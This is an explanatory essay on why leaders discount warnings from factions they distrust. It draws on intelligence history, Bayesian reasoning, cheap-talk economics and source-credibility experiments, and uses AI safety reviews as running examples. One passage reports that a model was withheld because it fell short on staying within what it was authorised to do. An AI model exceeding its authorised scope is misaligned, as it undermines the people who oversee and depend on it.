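# How decision-makers discount assessments from factions they distrust

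## What it means to discount an assessment because of its source

Leaders of governments and companies rely on specialists to warn them of dangers they cannot examine themselves, and they often give a warning less weight because of who wrote it. Suppose a chief executive receives a memo a week before a product launch that describes a fault that could expose customers' bank details and recommends a one-month delay. She postpones the launch if the author is an engineer she has trusted for ten years, but goes ahead on schedule if an identical memo comes from a department that competes with the product team for money and staff.

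The memo is an *assessment*, a reasoned judgment about facts or risks that specialists write to inform someone else's decision. The chief executive is the *decision-maker*, the person or body with authority to act on an assessment or set it aside. The competing department is a *source faction*, a group that produced an assessment and that the decision-maker sees as a rival camp with its own aims. A department that wants only to protect customers is still a source faction if the executive sees it as such a rival. *Discounting* an assessment means letting it change one's beliefs less than the same content would if it came from a trusted source.

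Discounting concerns what the executive believed, so the launch alone does not prove that the executive discounted anything. Discounting is also not always a mistake, because a reader who knows that a department exaggerates has a reason to give its memos less weight, and how much less is a question of probability.

Trust matters because an assessment includes judgments as well as facts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for American intelligence analysts, defines a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. A reader can accept every fact in a memo and still reject its conclusion because she doubts the assumptions used to reach it or the motives of the people who chose them.

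### Analysts and the people they advise

American intelligence officers have argued about this relationship for decades, and their procedures show how an assessment reaches decision-makers. The most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of all the intelligence agencies on one question of national security. Senior officials or congressional leaders usually request it. As the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* explains, a senior specialist then circulates terms of reference, which set the key questions, the drafters and the schedule. Analysts write a draft, and agency representatives negotiate over the text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), an agency that disagrees may have its view recorded in the text or a footnote. The agency heads then consider the estimate, and it goes to the president,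 senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

As Director of Central Intelligence, Webster (1987) told the White House in *Letter to Frank C. Carlucci from William H. Webster* that the policymakers who will use an estimate may influence its questions but not its answers, and that they do not attend the meetings where agencies settle the text.

The case for separating analysts from policy officials comes largely from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967. Kent feared that analysts who worked directly for a policy official would bend their findings towards that official's wishes. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, he thought good administration could cure most drawbacks of such an arrangement, but not this one. As a compromise, he proposed keeping analysts in a separate organisation while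 using every available means to acquaint them with the officials they serve. *IC Analytic Standards* notes that Congress has since required that someone be responsible for keeping finished intelligence objective and independent of political considerations.

Kent held that too much distance between analysts and policymakers did more harm than too much closeness, because policymakers do not naturally trust analysts' work or believe that analysts will answer for their mistakes. The political philosopher Willmoore Kendall objected to Kent's whole conception of this relationship. He wanted analysts to help elected leaders achieve their aims by showing which parts of a situation the United States could influence. Brown (2020) revives the complaint in *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* and asks whether Kent's academic ideal has reduced the influence of intelligence. Both sides face the difficulty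 that independence protects an assessment from its readers' wishes but also makes it easier for those readers to see the analysts as another camp.

Distrust can also grow without rivalry. *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations* (Davis, 2003) draws on lecture notes in which Kent described analysts' dread of missing an important event. That dread leads them to warn too often. Policymakers know this, and each false alarm further lowers the analysts' credibility. A policymaker who discounts their assessments for this reason is reacting to their track record, not to a belief that they want his policy to fail.

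Companies that build advanced AI models have a similar split between the staff who evaluate a model and the people who decide on its release. A *safety assessment* is an AI developer's internal judgment of how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That judgment obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage of development or deployment.

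Such judgments can prevail. When OpenAI withheld a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained that the model fell short on staying within what it was authorised to do (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). But outsiders cannot always tell who makes the judgments. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

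### Other reasons why a warning may have no effect

In Kent's account, a warning fails if nobody reads it, if the reader does not believe it, or if the reader believes it without fully absorbing it. Distrust of the source explains only some of the failures of belief. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) similarly ask why policymakers accept some warnings from some sources and ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Anyone who blames distrust for a failed warning has to rule out at least five other explanations.

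A chief executive who never saw a rival department's memo cannot have discounted it. Memos may go unread because, as Kent reminded his students, a policymaker already has a full-time job and more paper than he can read. Secrecy can have the same result. The Congressional Research Service describes how fear of leaks may confine a major initiative to a very small circle of advisers and exclude most intelligence officers. Distribution lists, briefing logs and diaries can establish whether a memo reached its reader. If it didn't, an investigator should still find out who stopped it, because an assistant who withholds a department's memos because the boss despises their writers is acting on the boss's distrust. A leader who uses no assessments at all, or only the agreeable ones, shows *neglect*, a different problem that need not involve hostility to any particular source.

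**Someone softened the assessment before it reached the decision-maker.** John McLaughlin, a deputy head of the CIA who oversaw the estimates, told the staff of the 9/11 Commission that negotiation waters down judgments. In his review, Webster conceded that his own system could lose "sharp edges of insight" as more people joined in. PeaceLab's *Warning about conflicts and pandemics* (2020) likewise places part of the blame for unheeded warnings on the experts who give them.

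Successive drafts can show whether an assessment was weakened before it reached the decision-maker. American intelligence analysts must use a fixed vocabulary of likelihood, in which "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent and "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, so an editor who deletes "very" lowers the forecast probability. A decision-maker who then responds mildly has not discounted the assessment, because the response fits the wording. If the editor made the change to suit a policy, the fault is *politicisation*, which occurred before the decision-maker saw the text.

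*Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, whoever supplied it. Davis (2003), in *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, observes that policymakers raise or lower the standard of proof when a judgment could damage their plans. He recalls an analyst who reported reliable evidence of a development that undermined an administration's initiative. A critic replied that the evidence would not secure a murder conviction in an American court. But CIA director William Casey told analysts, on the Soviet role in international terrorism, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, a standard that would not rule out any plausible suspicion. Because these examples involve different officials and subjects, they only suggest that the standard changes with the conclusion. To show that it does, an investigator would need to compare how the same decision-maker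 responded to welcome and unwelcome reports from the same authors.

The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that much of the friction between presidents and intelligence analysts arises because presidents of every party need to lead with confidence in an ambiguous world. Analysts who dwell on the ambiguity make that harder, even if the president has no quarrel with them, so vanity and ideology are not the only causes.

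**The decision-maker believed the warning and accepted the risk.** The chief executive might think the rival department's memo completely correct and still launch, because a month's delay would make her miss the Christmas season. Kent noted that warning is much easier than preparing, and guessed that even a minor crisis in a small country could occupy a hundred officials. People can also agree on the odds and disagree about what to do. Davis points out that an analyst who puts the odds at three to one against an event is ready to move on, while an official with a policy to advance may think a one-in-four chance well worth pursuing.

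A decision-maker's belief in a risk shows in her actions and records. For example, an executive who sets money aside for compensation, prepares a plan to withdraw the product or signs a statement accepting the risk has shown that she took the danger seriously. Her claim to have weighed the risk carefully is weak evidence if she first made it after the harm occurred.

**The assessment was weak on its merits.** In late 1990, American intelligence assessments predicted that a war to expel Iraq from Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of this prediction. The ground war ended in days, with relatively few American casualties. A former committee staff member later complained that the senators had never received a comparison of American and Iraqi forces. A reader who noticed this omission had reason to doubt the assessments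 regardless of who wrote them.

The outcome can be a misleading test of an assessment's merit, as the Cuban missile crisis shows. In September 1962 Kent's office estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, but the CIA's director, John McCone, thought that it would. According to the CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, the United States discovered the missiles only because McCone ignored his analysts' advice and pressed for reconnaissance flights. He headed the agency whose analysts he overruled, so rivalry between camps does not explain his choice well. Yet his warning rested on intuition. Kent argued afterwards that it would not have prevailed over the president's leading experts on the Soviet Union, who told him that they had believed the estimate. McCone was right, but a fair-minded reader in September could still have found his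 case poorly supported.

The better test is whether competent readers with no stake in the dispute would have raised the same objections at the time. Davis also advises analysts to take criticism of their methods seriously and fix the faults, which serves as another test because it exposes any politically motivated objections. If the executive complains that the rival department tested too few accounts, and still dismisses the memo after the department has tested enough, the number of accounts was probably never the reason for dismissing it.

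### Changing the source and changing the conclusion

Distrust of the source and dislike of the conclusion are the hardest pair to separate, because both lead to disbelief and readers can justify either with the same complaints about evidence. One way to separate them is to keep the content the same and change the source, as in the story of the two memos. If readers give the same content different weight under different names, the difference is a *source effect*. The other way is to keep the source the same and change the conclusion. Suppose the rival department writes one memo against the launch and another, equally well argued, in favour of it. If the executive demands more proof for the memo against the launch, she is reacting to the conclusion.

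Combining the comparisons gives four possible memos. The table shows how much weight an executive who wants to launch would give each memo if only one of the two explanations were true.

| Memo | She only distrusts the rival department | She only dislikes bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted engineer opposes the launch | Full weight | Reduced weight |
| Rival department opposes the launch | Reduced weight | Reduced weight |
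| Trusted engineer supports the launch | Full weight | Full weight |
| Rival department supports the launch | Reduced weight | Full weight |

Distrust of the source and dislike of the conclusion both predict that the executive will discount a rival department's memo opposing the launch. Historians usually find cases like this, because a faction becomes known as a rival by repeatedly bringing conclusions the leader does not want. The engineer's warning and the rival's endorsement are more useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because each memo has only an unwelcome conclusion or a distrusted source. Even the endorsement is hard to interpret, since a rival who speaks against its own interest may deserve extra belief. The executive may also have both reactions and ask her hardest questions about bad news from people she distrusts.

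An experimenter can write all four memos and assign readers to them at random. But a real decision happens only once, two groups rarely submit the same text, and a leader who has read one version cannot read the second without being influenced by the first.

Historians have only partial evidence of why a reader discounted an assessment. Notes in the margin are valuable because the reader wrote them before the outcome was known, and usually for a small audience. A note that the authors "would say that" suggests distrust of the source, while a note disputing a figure suggests an objection to the content. Reasons given in meetings or letters are more plentiful but less reliable, because an official who distrusts a department will often find it more respectable to criticise its methods than to admit the distrust. Davis reports that analysts have trouble telling honest criticism of their work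 from complaints that arise from policy disputes.

The best evidence is often how the decision-maker responds to the same claim from another source. If the executive dismisses the rival department's memo on Monday, then postpones the launch on Thursday after the engineer repeats its findings, distrust is a strong candidate explanation. But the engineer's agreement is new information, and she may have learned other things in those three days that changed her mind. The case for distrust is strongest when the engineer ran no tests of his own and only passed on the department's work under his name.

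## When distrust justifies giving a report less weight

A reader should discount a report more if its authors would often have written the same thing when there was no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this relationship precise.

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model, and experience suggests that one in ten models of this kind is dangerous. The *prior*, the probability of danger before any report, is therefore 10 per cent. A safety team tests each model and either flags it as dangerous or stays silent. One manager trusts the team and believes it flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, she expects it to flag 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 180 of the 900 safe ones. A third of the 270 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises her estimate from 10 to 33 per cent.

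A second manager thinks the team wants to slow the product down and flags almost everything, including 99 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of safe ones. Out of 100 dangerous models and 900 safe ones, he therefore expects the team to flag 99 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. Only 99 of those 819 flagged models are dangerous, so a flag raises his estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 12 per cent.

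The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a report is if the danger is real than if it is not. It is 90 divided by 20, or 4.5, for the trusting manager, and 99 divided by 80, or about 1.24, for the suspicious manager. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger before the report by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. For the trusting manager, odds of 1 to 9 become 4.5 to 9, or one chance in three.

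Given his figures, the suspicious manager should also react strongly if the team stays silent. He expects the team to stay silent about only one dangerous model and 180 safe ones, so silence should lower his estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous to about 0.6 per cent.

| | Trusting manager | Suspicious manager |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 90% | 99% |
| Safe models flagged | 20% | 80% |
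| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 4.5 | 1.24 |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 33% | 12% |
| Chance of danger after silence | 1.4% | 0.6% |

The blog post *Calibrate Your Ad Response* uses car advertisements to illustrate the general rule that nobody should expect a piece of information to change an estimate on average. If seeing an advertisement makes a buyer like a car more, learning that the company chose not to show her one should make her like it less. By the suspicious manager's figures, a flag raises his estimate by 2 points in 819 cases out of 1,000, and silence lowers it by more than 9 points in the other 181, so the changes average out to zero. He contradicts himself if he dismisses flags because "they flag everything" but is equally unmoved when the team stays silent.

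### From belief to decision

Whether a smaller update changes a decision depends on the stakes. Suppose that delaying a release does 1 unit of harm but prevents 5 units if the model is dangerous. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds one in five. After the team flags the model, the trusting manager expects a delay to prevent 1.7 units of harm, so she delays. The suspicious manager expects it to prevent only 0.6, so he launches. Neither is reasoning badly, and they decide differently only because they disagree about how far to trust the team.

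If the harm would be 10 units, the threshold falls to one in ten and both managers should delay. The suspicious manager now expects a delay to avert 1.2 units of harm for a loss of 1 unit. Before the report he had no reason to prefer either course, so even though he discounts it heavily, it is enough to make delay the better choice.

Even with a harm of 5, when the flag doesn't change his decision, he should remember the 2-point increase in his estimate. If four teams with the same habits tested the model separately and all flagged it, his estimate would reach 21 per cent, and he should delay. His estimate would never reach that level if he discarded each report as it arrived.

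Distrust therefore justifies a smaller update, but it seldom justifies ignoring a report. A report deserves no weight only if its likelihood ratio is 1, meaning the team is as likely to flag a safe model as a dangerous one. The suspicious manager does not believe that, even though he thinks the team flags four in five safe models.

### Why a conflict of interest makes messages vaguer

The managers have so far treated the team's habits as fixed. But a team that wants more caution than its manager may choose its words with his reaction in mind. Economists call messages *cheap talk* if they are free to send and the receiver cannot verify them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a receiver can learn from such messages before acting. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In every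 equilibrium, the sender divides the range of possibilities into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth.

A simple version of the model, from *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky 2024), shows why. Suppose danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100, and the manager wants precaution to match it. The team always wants 10 points more precaution than he does. If he took its figures literally, the team would report a danger of 20 as 30. He would learn to subtract 10, the team would start adding 20, and soon he could infer nothing from its exact figures.

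The team can still report truthfully if it uses two broad categories, however. Suppose it says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The manager responds to the middle of the reported range, taking 15 points of precaution for "low" and 65 for "high". A team that finds a danger of 20 wants 30 points of precaution. It truthfully says "low" because 15 is closer to what it wants than 65. The team would benefit from exaggerating slightly, but not from jumping to the next category.

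The team's messages can distinguish fewer levels of danger as the conflict of interest grows. In this example, they can distinguish five levels if the team wants 2 extra points of precaution, three if it wants 5, and two if it wants 10. If it wants 25 or more, its messages carry no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original article's proof that such equilibria exist, and published a correct proof of the theorem in a *Corrigendum*.

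In this version of the model, the team gains nothing from its bias because the manager allows for that bias, so precautions are right on average from his point of view. Vague reports leave both sides worse off, but the team cannot make finer categories believable.

Ignoring the team can also make its reports less informative. Wolitzky explains that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. A manager who announces that he no longer reads the safety team's memos may later find that they have become worthless. He could then cite their poor quality to defend ignoring them, even though he helped cause it.

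Even an extremely biased team may provide useful information. If the team wanted maximum precaution whatever it found, nothing it said about the size of a single danger would be credible, but it might still be believable about which of two dangers is worse. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller cares only about making a sale, yet she truthfully tells a buyer which of two goods is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. He questions how robust such results are, because the seller has to be indifferent between the two messages, and a slight preference for selling one of the goods could change which one she recommends.

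### The value of a biased adviser

In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) found that, under certain reasonable conditions, decision-makers should seek out advisers who lean the way they already do rather than neutral ones, even if biased advice is no easier to get. He assumed only that decision-makers maximise their own expected benefit and that advice is imperfect.

Suppose the product team at the managers' company is eager to launch, and warns against only 30 per cent of dangerous models and 1 per cent of safe ones. If 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the team warns against 30 of those and 9 of the safe ones, so its warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 to 77 per cent. If the harm would be only twice as bad as a delay, a manager should delay only when the chance of danger exceeds 50 per cent. A flag from the trusted safety team raises it to just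 33 per cent, so only the product team's advice is useful to a manager who leans this strongly towards launching.

By the same logic, an alarmist adviser can be more useful than a trusted one. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as a delay, a manager should delay unless the chance of danger is below 1 per cent. Silence from the trusted safety team lowers the chance only to 1.4 per cent, so she would delay whatever that team did. If the team really flagged as freely as the suspicious manager believes, its flags would be weak evidence, but it would rarely stay silent about a real danger. Its silence would then lower the chance to 0.6 per cent, and she could launch.

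Neutral advice is better when the harm is moderately worse than a delay. If the harm is five times as bad as a delay, acting on the trusted safety team's flags reduces total losses by 180 units per 1,000 models compared with always launching, while acting on the product team's warnings reduces them by 111.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the harm a proposal could do, which matters most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes. By this logic, a leader who chooses like-minded advisers would be negligent not to act on their bad news.

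Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built a cheap-talk model on Calvert's work and found that the best adviser has the same leaning as the decision-maker. Their model also shows when a decision-maker can disregard an opposed adviser. Suppose a manager expects a launch to bring a gain of 4, plus or minus an amount of up to 10 that only the adviser can see. An adviser whose starting estimate is a gain of 0 warns against the launch whenever that amount is negative. His warning lowers the manager's expected gain to −1, so she cancels. An adviser whose starting estimate is a loss of 5 warns against the launch unless the amount is above 5. Even if she believes he is sincere, his warning lowers her expected gain only to 1.5, so she launches anyway. With these numbers, an adviser's warnings stop affecting the decision once his starting estimate falls below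 −2.

Relying on advisers who agree with the decision-maker also has drawbacks. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) studied advisers who want the same outcome as the decision-maker but start with different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees has more reason to gather evidence but reveals less of what he finds. On balance, the decision-maker should still choose an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considered a leader who can consult a less informed ally, a better informed but more biased adviser, or both. As the better informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the ally, because this keeps the other adviser truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the better informed adviser instead.

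The product team's warning is a *statement against interest*, a claim that would harm its author's interests if believed. Such claims are stronger evidence because people seldom make them when they are false. In the example, the product team's warning has a likelihood ratio of 30, compared with 4.5 for the trusted safety team. Similarly, in cheap-talk theory, a sender who always wants more precaution can credibly admit that the danger is as low as possible, because he gains nothing by saying so falsely.

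A neutral mediator can be less credible than a biased one. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Kydd considers a mediator who tells one side in a dispute to make a concession because its opponent is ready to fight. A mediator who cares only about avoiding war has a strong incentive to say this even if it is untrue, Kydd wrote in a working paper that the Harvard Gazette quoted in *Which side are you on?* (2002). This advice is easier to believe from a mediator who would like that side to win.

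A reader has to identify the author's interests correctly before giving this extra credit. A safety team that approves a launch may seem to be acting against its own interest, but its head may want a promotion from the executive who is eager to launch. The approval then isn't against the head's interest, and its likelihood ratio could be close to 1.

### Updating without complete trust

The two managers each had a definite opinion of the team's habits, but many readers only half suspect that a source does not work the way it claims. Noor and Yang ask what such a reader can rationally believe in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, a working paper from September 2026.

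Noor and Yang begin with a set of axioms describing someone who follows Bayes' rule and completely trusts the source's stated reliability. One axiom, Homogeneity, requires that only the ratio between the two reporting rates matters. A flag that a team gives to 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones should have the same effect as one it gives to 9 per cent and 2 per cent, because the ratio is 4.5 in both cases. Noor and Yang argue that complete trust, in behavioural terms, amounts to this property. A reader with doubts may find a rare message suspicious because it is rare. For example, a text message asking for money may cause concern if it comes from a relative, but it looks like a scam if it comes from a work acquaintance.

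Their main result is that a reader who satisfies all the other axioms but not Homogeneity still behaves as a Bayesian. She acts as if each report comes from the stated process with some probability, which measures her trust, and from a different process otherwise. The rate that she uses for each kind of model is:

perceived rate = trust × stated rate + (1 − trust) × rate under the other process

Suppose the safety team says it flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. A manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is true and a 50 per cent chance that the team flags every model. Noor and Yang give an example of the same kind of suspicion, in which a strategic sender always gives the report that suits her. The manager expects the team to flag 95 per cent of dangerous models and 60 per cent of safe ones, so a flag raises her estimate of the chance of danger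 from 10 to 15 per cent. It also lowers her trust in the team from 50 to 21 per cent, because a team that flags everything is more likely to flag this model. If the team doesn't flag the model, her trust rises to 100 per cent and her estimate falls to 1.4 per cent, the same as if she had trusted the team from the start.

If the team had stated rates of 9 and 2 per cent, a flag would raise her estimate only to 10.6 per cent. This is a problem for a team that hopes to win over a suspicious reader by saving its alarms for serious cases. Unless she already believes the team is restrained, she will think a rare alarm more likely came from a team with an agenda.

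The result makes it harder to call a discount irrational. A reader who suspects that some reports have nothing to do with the facts will react less than she would if she fully trusted the source. Psychologists call this pattern conservatism and often treat it as a bias. Limited trust can also produce a form of confirmation bias, and even a "backfire" in which beliefs move against the evidence. An observer who sees only that a manager underreacted cannot tell whether she reasoned badly or doubted the source. Such doubts are common. In an experiment by Hu, cited by Noor and Yang, 95 per cent of subjects behaved as though they were not completely confident in how the information had been generated.

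The theory still rules out some behaviour. Suppose a manager would launch after a flag from either of two test procedures, but refuses to launch when she does not know which one produced the flag. These choices violate one of the axioms that Noor and Yang keep, so limited trust cannot justify them. Another axiom excludes a reader whose beliefs never respond to any report, so in their model trust can be very low but never zero.

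A reader can be consistent and still be badly wrong. The theorem does not restrict the source of her suspicion, so a manager who gives an honest team a 1 per cent chance of being honest still satisfies every axiom. A critic of the manager's discount would do better to question her evidence for such low trust than to accuse her of breaking the rules of probability.

### "The source is biased, so the report can be ignored"

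People who dismiss a report because of its source rarely spell out their reasoning. A complete version might run as follows:

1. The safety team wants to delay the launch.
2. A team that wants a delay would flag the model whether or not it was dangerous.
3. A flag that would appear in either case says nothing about the danger.
4. A report that says nothing about the danger should not affect the decision.
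5. The manager can therefore ignore the flag.

The team may well want a delay. Bayes' rule supports ignoring a flag that the team would raise whether the model was safe or dangerous, because such a flag is uninformative. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a team that wants a delay would flag safe and dangerous models alike.

That claim confuses bias with unreliability. A team is biased if it wants a particular outcome, and unreliable if its reports do a poor job of separating dangerous models from safe ones. A team can want a delay and still test carefully, because it cares about its reputation or because it wants delays only when they would prevent harm. Even by the suspicious manager's own figures, the biased team's flags contain some information. Conversely, a team with no stake in the launch may be unreliable because it lacks time or skill. Bias also doesn't have to involve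 deceit. In the experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, participants' private judgments matched their public ones, which suggests that they believed their biased assessments.

*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2018) analyzes how a rational voter should treat messages from a source that may be trying to manipulate him. If the source shares his political goals, he can act as if the message were true. If he doesn't know the source's goals, he may discount or ignore the message. If the source's goals are opposed to his, its attack on a candidate can rationally increase his support for that candidate. But this reversal only happens if the source mistakenly wrote for a trusting audience, and a safety team that knows its manager is suspicious is unlikely to keep making that mistake.

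Distrust is an even weaker reason to discount a report when the manager can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that economists usually study one of two extremes, either cheap talk, where people can lie freely, or verifiable disclosure, where they can withhold information but cannot lie. If the safety team attaches a script that makes the model reveal customers' bank details, and the manager's own engineers run it and see the details, the manager knows the fault exists, whatever the team hoped to achieve by reporting it.

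A team's motives still matter because they can affect what it leaves out of its report. If a harmless model gives an alarming answer once in every 100 attempts on average, a team that tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one to put in its memo. The manager can accept the example as genuine and still ask how many attempts it took. The answer may justify giving the report less weight, but the question is about the evidence, so she should ask it of a trusted team too.

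A manager may answer that the team has shown itself unreliable by calling a safe model dangerous, so he does not need to infer this from its bias. His reasoning is circular if his only reason for thinking the model safe is the opinion the report disputes, because he is using that opinion to dismiss a challenge to it. In simulations, communities can split into lasting camps when members trust only people who agree with them.

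*Who's the Expert?* (Singleton and Booth, 2022) shows how an independent test can help decide which of two conflicting sources to trust. Two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a certain disease, and the disagreement alone doesn't settle who is right, because nobody knows which of them to trust. It then emerges that the first doctor had earlier said another patient did not have the disease, when a reliable blood test showed that he did. This is a reason to doubt her judgment of that disease and to side with the second doctor about the patient in dispute. A company can similarly compare a team's past flags with what happened afterwards, provided the team's skill has not changed much between cases.

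A good reply to the charge of circularity is that prior beliefs are legitimate evidence about a source, and it would be foolish to set them aside whenever someone disagrees. If a team reported that a spelling checker could break into a bank, a manager would be right to trust the team less. Noor and Yang's model supports this reply. The manager who began with a 10 per cent estimate of danger and 50 per cent trust ended with 21 per cent trust after a flag. If she had begun with a 50 per cent estimate of danger, the same flag would have left her trust at 35 per cent. The team loses more credibility with a reader who finds its report less plausible, and that reader is not making a mistake.

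But she may count the report against the team only once. Her new estimate of 15 per cent already reflects the trust she lost in the team because of the flag. If she goes back to her original 10 per cent and judges the same flag again with her reduced trust of 21 per cent, she gets 12 per cent. A third round gives 10.5 per cent, and further rounds bring her closer still to 10 per cent. Each step looks like an application of Bayes' rule, but she is counting the same disagreement several times and so ends up disregarding the evidence.

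The reply also depends on how well founded the prior is. A manager can reasonably weigh his 10 per cent against a surprising flag if it comes from the record of earlier models. But if he got it from the product team's assurances, he is judging one interested party by whether it agrees with another.

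## What experiments show about messages from distrusted sources

Experimenters can attribute the same assessment to two different sources, a comparison historians rarely find in the record. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on current controversies, such as whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic-powered submarine. Each article ended with the name of its supposed author or publication. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, while others saw the identical article attributed to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a survey five days earlier, 94 per cent of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1 per cent had rated Pravda trustworthy. Each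 topic had one article for and one against, and either article could be attributed to either source.

Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, which gave 244 cases of a student reading an article. Hovland and Weiss took the share of cases in which the student moved towards the article's position and subtracted the share in which the student moved away. The result was 23.0 per cent for trusted sources and 6.6 per cent for distrusted ones. Students who distrusted a source were less willing to believe the article, but they learned its facts about equally well. They answered 81.5 per cent of quiz questions correctly, compared with 84.0 per cent for trusted sources.

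The effect varied widely by topic. On submarines, Oppenheimer produced a net shift of 36 per cent and Pravda produced none. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted produced a slightly larger net shift than Fortune magazine, but each source had about 30 readers, so chance could explain the difference.

Students also judged whether each article's facts justified its conclusion. Some students already agreed with the article and others did not, so their answers can be compared in much the same way as the chief executive's four memos.

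| Share who thought the conclusion justified | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Student already agreed | 71.7% | 51.2% |
| Student disagreed or had no opinion | 50.0% | 36.7% |

Attributing an article to a distrusted source lowered approval by about 20 points among students who already agreed with the article and by 13 points among the rest. Approval was also lower when the article did not match the student's own opinion, by about 22 points for a trusted source and 14 for a distrusted one. Both distrust of the source and resistance to the conclusion therefore seem to have lowered approval. The evidence about the source is firmer because the experimenters decided which name each student saw. They did not control the students' opinions, and some students may have disagreed because they knew something that the article left out.

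Four weeks later, agreement with trusted sources had fallen and agreement with distrusted ones had risen until the difference disappeared, leaving net shifts of about 12 and 14 per cent. Psychologists call the delayed gain for distrusted sources the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students remembered the argument but no longer spontaneously connected it with its author, so they lost their reason for rejecting it.

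Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a source and its position are so closely linked that thinking of the issue brings the source to mind. That is likely the case for a department that has opposed every launch for years, so its memos may not become more persuasive over time.

### Offers from opponents and policies with party labels

The Yale experiment had no neutral source, so it could not show whether Pravda's name made the article less persuasive or Oppenheimer's made it more so. A 1980s street survey of Americans, described by Ross (1995) in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*, did include one. Researchers asked passers-by about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When they attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90 per cent thought that it favoured the United States or treated both sides equally. The figure was 80 per cent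 when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 per cent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with the analysts, Gorbachev's name therefore lowered the figure more than Reagan's raised it.

*Reactive devaluation* is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested this in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side.

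That study also found the effect between factions on the same side. Jewish "hawks", who favoured a harder line, thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish "doves" did not.

Offers differ from assessments, however, because a negotiator chooses the terms of an offer to benefit her own side. The other side can therefore infer something about what the terms are worth from the fact that she proposed them, which makes reactive devaluation easier to defend than it first appears. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) argues that when proposals are uncertain, it is reasonable to treat an opponent's support as information. An opponent's reaction can matter even when he did not write the proposal. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to* a proposed concession,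 Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had offered, and their opinion of it depended on whether the news report said that the Palestinians had accepted or rejected it.

This defence applies less well to a test result. A fault that exposes customers' bank details is equally serious whichever department finds it. The department's identity matters only in judging whether the fault is real and whether the memo describes it fairly.

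Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) compared the influence of party positions with that of policy content. Cohen showed liberal and conservative American students either a generous welfare programme or a harsh one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous programme and conservatives the harsh one. But when he told them where the parties stood, both groups supported whichever programme their own party supposedly backed, almost regardless of its content. The labels also changed what students assumed about the programme's factual qualities and its moral meaning.

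The students denied that their party had influenced them but expected it to influence other people, especially their political opponents. A decision-maker who sincerely says that she judged a memo on its merits may therefore be mistaken. Cohen's experiments are less informative about distrust alone, because a label could attract students to their own party as well as put them off the other one.

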